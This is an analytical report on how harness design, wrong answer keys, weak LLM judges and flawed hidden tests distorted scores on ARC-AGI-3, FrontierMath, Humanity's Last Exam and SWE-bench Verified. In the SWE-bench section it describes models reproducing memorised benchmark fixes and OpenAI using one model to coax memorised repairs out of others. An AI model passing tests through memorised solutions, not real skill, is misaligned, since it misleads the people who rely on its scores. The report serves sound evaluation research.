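ARC Prize's harness sent every model the same short prompt, along with the current board and the recent history, and provided no tools. According to the prompt, the model's whole reply would be carried over to the next turn. But a reasoning model does most of its work in private text before it replies, and the harness did not carry that text over.

Some models therefore played with almost no memory of their own ideas. ARC Prize reported in a series of posts on 1 June, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only the name of an action, such as "ACTION1". They left themselves no notes, because the prompt only hinted that notes would be useful. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to make this explicit. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, since that would have cost about $40,000. The launch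 scores of 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the old prompt.

Missing notes can't fully explain the low scores. Other models wrote out their reasoning in their replies, yet the best score at launch, by Claude Opus 4.6, was 0.5%. With the new prompt, Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%.

In its May analysis of 160 replays, ARC Prize had attributed the failures to the models themselves. It reported that the models noticed what a key did but did not turn this into a theory of the game, mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Frogger, and finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next. The last failure is what one would expect from a model whose reasoning is discarded after each move. The mistaken analogies are harder to blame on the harness, although a model that has to interpret the board afresh every turn has more chances to misread it.

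The replays are also open to interpretation. According to ARC Prize's May analysis, Opus 4.7 had correctly understood ar25's mirrored movement by its fourth step. According to the June posts, the same model needed 136 actions to get through that level by brute force and never put the rule into words. The two accounts may describe different runs. ARC Prize had to analyse GPT-5.5 runs made in a special mode, because the runs behind the official score returned no reasoning.

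### OpenAI changes two settings

OpenAI's researchers found GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% hard to reconcile with the model's other achievements, which included solving open problems in mathematics and finishing the video game Pokémon FireRed. They read through some of its attempts and described what they found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026.

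The model spent a long time on each move because it worked out the game from scratch every time. For example, it might conclude on move 12 that the third key rotates a bucket and that the bucket has to face the paint. On move 13 it could see that it had pressed the third key, and any brief note in its reply, but not the plan behind that move.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 boards fit. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so by the end of a level like that, the model could no longer see the first boards.

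OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels.

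OpenAI has an interest in this result. It ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study. It also measured the limit on the conversation in tokens instead of characters, which it says makes little difference. The headline figures combine the two settings, so they don't show how much each one contributed. But the explanation is simple and plausible, and OpenAI did not change the model.

Sol's rise to 38.3% has to be measured from 13.3%, because both scores come from the public games. Its 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, and starting from there would make a threefold gain look fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put the 38.3% next to both the 7.8% and the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored on the semi-private games. Since the two models' scores come from different games, they do not show that Sol was the better player. There is also no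 reliable way to convert scores between the two sets. The paper describes the public games as easier, and both Sol and Opus 4.8 did better on them, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

### The case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize had chosen a bare harness to treat a model like a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing, strategy or tools, and to compare every company's models through the same interface. It argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that a truly general system would not need special help with a new task.

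ARC Prize's main worry was that a harness can contain a lot of its builder's intelligence. To show this, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Less extreme harnesses raise the same problem. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets a model run code to search a record of its earlier moves. ARC Prize reports that researchers it hired developed such harnesses around three public games, and that it then tried them on the full public set. On a variant of a game called tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness, but on another game, bp35, it scored 0% both with and without it.

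The example does not fit very well with ARC Prize's conclusion that specially built harnesses do well on games their builders have seen but not on new ones. According to the paper, tr87 was not one of the three games the builders worked with, so the harness did carry over to at least one new game. Of the 14 people who tried bp35, 12 failed to beat it. These results are better evidence for ARC Prize's other conclusion, that the models could read the text version of the board well enough to play.

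The objection to hand-built harnesses is also weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no knowledge of the games and are available to any customer for any task. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general-purpose settings fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

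It is less clear what equal treatment would require. ARC Prize states that people and models received identical information, which is true of the instructions. But the people in San Francisco could remember what they had just been thinking without deliberately noting it, though they had no scratch pad or transcript of earlier boards. Letting a model keep its reasoning seems closer to the human situation than erasing it after every move, although neither matches it exactly.

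### GPT-6 Astra under both conditions

When GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote. The other, called the provider adapter, used OpenAI's memory features, which kept the model's private reasoning and summarised long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

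| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Most reports compared 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score in each column, but these come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both columns, the gain is 36 points. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the right-hand column may be due to chance.

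With the standard harness, the model scored worse at low reasoning effort than with private reasoning switched off. A likely explanation is that low effort moves some of the model's thinking out of the visible reply, which the harness keeps, and into private text, which it discards. ARC Prize does not discuss this, and a single run is weak evidence. But if this explanation is right, the standard harness penalised the model for reasoning in the way its developer had trained it to.

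The adapter also raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% when reasoning effort was set to none and there should have been little private reasoning to keep. This suggests that a better record of earlier turns helps apart from any benefit of keeping the model's private reasoning.

Memory also made the model cheaper to run. At maximum effort, the test cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $17,332 with the adapter. On games the model finished with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

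With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as many actions as a person, or fewer. It had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models learned to finish the games. The measure counts only actions, not cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

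### How much was the model and how much the memory

A comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread after the launch. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses and that her own publication, The Next Web, had printed them side by side. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

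Her headline goes too far in the other direction, since 55 points in less than two months is a huge improvement without the adapter. Standard-harness scores, all on the semi-private games, show how fast the models themselves were changing. The November figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| When | OpenAI | Anthropic |
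|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5: 0.43% | Opus 4.7: 0.18% |
| June–July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% | Opus 4.8: 1.5%, then Opus 5: 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% | Fable 5.2: 81.2% |

The June prompt change may explain some of the rise from May, particularly for OpenAI's models, which had not been writing notes, but it can't explain the later rises. Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable than comparisons within one column. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had.

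The gain can't be split neatly into 55 points from the better model and about 36 from the better memory, because the two effects don't simply add up. The adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. Similar features raised Sol's score by 25 points, on different games. A model needs some skill at working out rules before it has anything useful to remember, and a model that already scores in the nineties has little room to improve. Separating the two effects would require a score for Sol with the same adapter on the semi-private games, but ARC Prize's results list only Sol's 7.8% without it.

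That summer's models scored far higher with other harnesses. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the same games with the standard harness.

These results are not comparable with the official ones, because Zeng and colleagues designed their harness for this type of game and gave the models code to work with. They also reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better score. Even so, no software could have got a model with no ability at such games close to 99%, so a score of a few per cent was a very poor guide to what people could get these models to do.

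Enough engineering can also produce a high score on modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry to the 2026 prize competition that compressed a large open model to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agents tested their guesses with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. The best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The winner of the trial competition a year earlier, which had only three hidden games, scored 12.58%. Frieder credits many design and training choices, so the harness alone doesn't explain this result either.

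Practice could also explain part of the improvement in the models themselves. ARC Prize believes that developers had trained their models, by accident or on purpose, on a lot of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. It cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour code although nothing in the prompt mentioned it. Models can't memorise the ARC-AGI-3 test games if these are kept private, but developers can still train on thousands of similar games. The scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from such training and how much from a general ability to learn.

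### Scores at the end of 2026

ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November, list scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two models that ARC Prize tested in October scored far lower, with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%.

The list gives one score per release, and for the leading models that score was obtained with the provider's memory features. The leaders rank differently on the standard harness. By Faisal's figures, Fable 5.2 is first with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 70.3%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8%. The standard scores are useful for comparing how well models keep notes for themselves. The adapter scores are better evidence on the question the March headline raised, whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, because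 they show the models working with their memory intact.

On that evidence, the best models now can, at least for games of this kind. ARC Prize agrees that Astra matched and surpassed people on its measure of efficiency. It does not call the model AGI, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

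## FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam: wrong answer keys

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%) in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. Mathematicians had written and reviewed the problems, but some were still faulty, and a model that solved one of these correctly could get no credit. Reviewers found similar faults in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. A better harness would not have fixed these faults, because they were in the questions and the answer keys.

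### How FrontierMath is marked

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) is a collection of new, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) explains that a model can reason and run Python code within a limit of a million tokens, and then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The model gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise, and it does not submit a proof. Because the answers are large numbers or complicated objects, a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one.

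This design makes false positives rare, but it does nothing to prevent false negatives. Suppose a problem's author drops a factor of two in the last line of the solution. A model that solves the problem correctly will submit twice the number in the key and score zero. A person reading the model's argument might notice the author's mistake, but the grader only compares the two answers.

### From one error in 20 to two in five

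When FrontierMath came out, second reviews of a random sample of its problems had found errors in about one in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two more faults found in January 2026. The grader had been mishandling one problem, which GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved. The other problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. On 11 May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released version 2 a month later.

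| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

An unlucky sample can't explain why the first estimate was so low. If 42% of the problems had errors, even a sample of 20 would include at most one flawed problem just 0.03% of the time. The benchmark grew after the first check, and the later problems may have been worse, but the first reviewers probably missed most of the errors. To check an answer independently, a reviewer has to solve the problem, which can take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead may accept its mistakes.

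Version 2 may still contain errors, because an AI-assisted review has a harder time spotting wrong keys on problems that no model can solve. For those problems, there is no correct model answer to compare with the key.

### Why scores rose and rankings held

The corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements. The formula for a faulty grader explains both results. With almost no false positives, it reduces to c(1 − n), where c is the true solve rate and n is the false-negative rate. If correct solutions to every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3 were marked wrong, n was 0.43, and a model that could solve 87% of the problems would have scored about 50%.

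Actual scores came close to these numbers. GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on the old Tiers 1–3, calculated from the figures in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On version 2, its successor GPT-5.5 Pro scored 87.7% and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.0%, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by the consultancy Digital Applied, which took the figures from a secondary leaderboard. The corrections alone could account for a difference this large, though the newer models may well be better too.

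Rankings held because every model that solves a problem with a wrong key loses the same point. Three models that solve 80%, 60% and 40% of the problems would score 46%, 34% and 23%. Their order would stay the same, but the 20-point gaps would shrink to about 11, making similar models harder to tell apart.

OpenAI's access could have distorted the rankings if its models had learned the published answers, including the wrong ones, but there is no clear sign that they did. Epoch AI reports that in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant.

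Digital Applied also reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4. The two scores come from different sources, and the corrections alone can't explain the whole gain. Excluding two public examples, Tier 4 had 48 problems before the update and 41 after it. A score of 35.4% would be 17 of 48. In the best case, GPT-5.5 failed all 12 corrected problems before the update and solved them all after it, and Epoch removed none of the 17 it had already solved. It would then have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported score is higher, so chance or different test settings probably contributed.

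### The chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam

HLE covers far more subjects than FrontierMath, and its answers are often harder to check. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions. Most require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and independent experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no images. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

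One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of all matter on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that HLE's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

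HLE's makers, who include the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, acknowledge in their reply, the Nature paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), that reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full, so they offered rewards for error reports after the release. Before the release, they had also paid for two audits in which students from leading American universities worked through 200 questions each time. From these audits, they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

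A new review put the figure at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed, which the makers think is close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer. The makers add that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

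The point about multiple reviewers is good, since a lone critic can also be wrong. The other two points fit badly with the paper's abstract, which describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If outside experts can't confirm an answer, a model that disagrees with it isn't clearly wrong. Even by the makers' own figure, 18% of the answers in these subjects are open to dispute.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

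HLE was meant to be hard, so contributors first had to test each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each.

Ríos traces the high error rate to this selection. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so those are removed and 190 remain. All 50 questions with wrong keys stay in, because a correct answer does not match the key and the question looks hard. The benchmark ends up with 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong keys.

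In general, if w is the share of submissions with wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve,

share of wrong keys after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

The better the models used for filtering, the worse the result. With 5% wrong keys at the start, the formula gives:

| Sound questions the models solve | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
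| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question to HLE, and about 13,000 questions passed the screening against AI models. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would have wrong keys. The 5% is an assumption, some attempts may have been rewordings of earlier ones, and human reviewers later narrowed the 13,000 to 2,500. Even so, this kind of screening can turn a modest error rate among contributors into a serious one in the benchmark.

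Wrong keys are also concentrated among a strong model's failures, even in a benchmark without such a filter. If a model could solve 87% of the problems in FrontierMath's old Tiers 1–3 but lost the point on every faulty one, about 85% of its recorded failures would have come from faults in the test. Most of those failures would therefore not have been evidence of the model's limits.

### The same answers sheet, corrected

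A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all of HLE. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judged 668 questions sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, so they don't affect scores. One corrected answer was to a question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. If the same model does both, it should accept every token, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1, but the old key gave "less than 1".

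Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only the questions whose problem or answer they had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised only, original | Revised only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
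| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The correction breaks one tie but otherwise leaves the order of the models unchanged. Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the revised questions gives the share of the test that those questions made up. For most of the models, that share is about 26%, within the range that the filtering calculation suggests.

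The revised questions were also easier than the others. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right after correction, but only about 24% of the rest. Many of the revised questions may have passed HLE's difficulty check only because their keys were wrong, which would explain the gap. However, Zhai and colleagues used models to help check the answers, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to produce. The rest also includes the undecided questions, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

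Weaker models gained slightly more overall than the strongest ones, which the simple formula does not predict. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored about 20% on the faulty questions, so they had less to gain. They may have worked out what the question writers meant or seen the published answers in training, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

Wrong keys also affected HLE's other main finding, that models give wrong answers with great confidence. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. On the whole test it fell only from 45 to 36, so a good deal of real overconfidence remains.

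### When the judge makes the mistake

FrontierMath's grader is an ordinary program, but HLE's makers used a language model, o3-mini, to judge whether an answer matches the key. Such a judge can reject a right answer even when the key is correct.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues studied the problem in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026), using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics competition problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. To create a revised benchmark, Omni-MATH-2, the team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that required a proof, an estimate or an image, or that made no sense. They then had two judges, Omni-Judge (a low-cost model built for Omni-MATH) and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, mark the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems.

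| Model | Marked by Omni-Judge | Marked by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini moves from third place to first when the judge changes. The judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. They disagreed about the other 338, and two mathematicians checked 100 of these. Excluding cases where the benchmark itself was at fault, the mathematicians found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases. In one case, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the answer key had 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

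GPT-5's total differs by only one point between the judges because most of their disagreements cancelled out. The totals imply that Omni-Judge rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The disagreements did not cancel out for Gemini. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge gave Gemini 12 points less than GPT-5 mini did, and gave Kimi about four points more. A weak judge's mistakes can change the ranking because they can depend on how a model writes its answer, whereas a wrong key affects every model that solves the problem.

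Using a better judge does not fix errors in the answer key. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family, which includes 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. The judge, GPT-5 mini, followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong.

Both judges also handled unanswerable questions badly. GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve 28 problems with missing images, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem asked for the smallest positive whole number that appeared nowhere in the problems of a 2023 competition, which nobody could work out without the competition papers. GPT-5 got credit for the correct answer, 22, though it probably should not have. Ballon and colleagues see the answer as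 a sign that the competition may have been in GPT-5's training data.

### Which conclusions survive the corrections

The claim at FrontierMath's launch that no model could solve more than 2% of the problems holds up well. Even if 42% of the problems had been impossible to get credit for, a model scoring 2% would have solved only about 3.4% of the rest. Wrong keys lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, so they affected the later results most.

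According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Epoch estimated in October 2025 that models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath and had solved 57% of the problems at least once. If all the errors found later caused correct answers to be marked wrong, only 58% of the problems could earn credit. If only the fatal errors flagged in May did so, the figure was about 67%. The apparent limit on the models was therefore largely due to errors in the answer key.

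The corrected scores support the conclusion that by mid-2026 the best models could solve most of these problems when only the final answer counted. They are weaker evidence about how the models reached those answers. No model had solved one of the Tier 4 problems until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The scores also don't show whether a model can write a complete proof, which mathematics olympiads test more directly.

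Small differences between the leading models should also be read with caution. Digital Applied writes that Claude Fable 5 clearly leads Tier 4, with 88% against 78% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so the lead is four problems and could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps are more reliable. LLM Reference, using Epoch's data, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max far behind both, at 46.3%, or 19 of the 41 problems.

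Epoch's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, doesn't use answer keys. It consists of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Someone could still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly, but a valid proof is no longer marked wrong because of an error in an answer key.

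## SWE-bench and its successors: tests that reject good code and accept bad code

SWE-bench is a benchmark in which AI models try to repair real faults in open-source software. The grader runs tests that the software's own developers wrote, which seems safer than comparing a mathematical answer with a key that may be wrong. The results became a standard measure of programming skill. In 2026 OpenAI found that many of these tests rejected correct repairs, and METR found that human developers would turn down about half of the repairs that passed.

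### From a bug report to a hidden test

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, usually on the website GitHub. A user who notices a fault posts a description of it, called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. The pull request normally contains the repair and new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

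The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects into tasks. For each task, the harness restores the code to its state before the fix and gives the model the text of the issue. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the grader then runs new tests to check whether the model fixed the issue and some older tests to check whether it broke anything else. The model never sees these tests, and its code must pass both sets.

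The programmer who wrote the new tests had already chosen the names, the wording of messages and the scope of the repair, often after discussion with the maintainers, but the model gets only the original complaint. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had noticed that a function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting. The hidden test checks for a warning with an exact text, including the version in which the setting would disappear, so a model that sensibly made the setting work would fail.

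OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could work on their own, so it didn't want the test to underrate them. Working with SWE-bench's creators, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three people read each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid repairs. In total, they removed 68.3%. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

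The best score for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults.

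In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail of the human repair that the issue did not mention. One of these comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagram-drawing program to read type hints, the notes programmers add to say what kind of value a variable holds. The human repair included a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the test file loads that function by name. If the function does not exist, Python stops with an error before it runs any of the tests in the file. A model could do everything requested in the issue and still fail because it gave its helper another name or did not need one.

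In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the issue did not describe. One example involves a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The function finds roots in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division counts. According to the issue, it misses zero as a root when the remainder is zero. The human pull request fixed this and two other reported faults in the same function, and the hidden tests check all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described fault correctly but fail the tests because of the other two, which the issue did not mention.

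The remaining seven tasks had assorted other problems.

If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% is about 404 tasks, which would be 97% of the sound ones. In that case, the leading models were already close to the maximum score, and the tests caused most of the slowdown.

The 59.4% does not apply to Verified as a whole, since OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are concentrated among those. But nobody audited the other 362 tasks, so 82 flawed tasks is a minimum. Even this minimum is 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI does not explain why its 2024 review let so many flawed tasks through. The later reviewers had an advantage, because they looked only at tasks that had given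 a strong model trouble, and twice as many of them examined each task.

Later scores exceeded the 83.6% ceiling. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled scores from the developers' own reports, including 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. To reach 95.5%, Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed tasks, or more if it failed any of the sound ones. OpenAI had called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", but most were evidently possible. A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the human repair or if it guesses the unstated details that the test checks. For example, it could plausibly guess the name `get_annotation` for a function that gets annotations.

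### Repairs from memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a new option called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the option had been "added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without having seen SWE-bench.

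These 31 tasks change the estimate of how much room for improvement was left. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on Verified, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. That is 400 tasks. If 31 of them were flawed, the model solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, and had about 50 left to solve. Counting all 400 as sound would raise the figure to 96%.

OpenAI then searched more widely for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It gave GPT-5 the human repair and the hidden tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the human repair or specific wording from the issue for at least some tasks.

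The most convincing published example involves Gemini. Given only the identification number of a Django task, it returned the description and the repair, including the exact pattern that usernames have to match. It could only have learned these in training. The Claude example is weaker. Opus 4.5 recited several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, along with the comment above them, but the human repair deleted those lines, and every model that attempts the task can read them in the old code. Reciting them shows only that Opus knew Astropy. GPT-5's question had also already mentioned what the repair was supposed to stop.

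OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score, but it reports that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, because they had details that the issue left out. This makes unfair tests more damaging than the wrong answers in FrontierMath, which took the same point from every model that solved the problem. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't mention, a model that memorized the fix can outscore a better programmer that works only from the issue.

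In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

### A replacement with more instructions

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, had designed Pro to avoid both problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Anyone can download 731 of them, 858 stay private for later checks, and 276 come from the unpublished code of start-up companies. The public projects all have "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter companies from training on the code.

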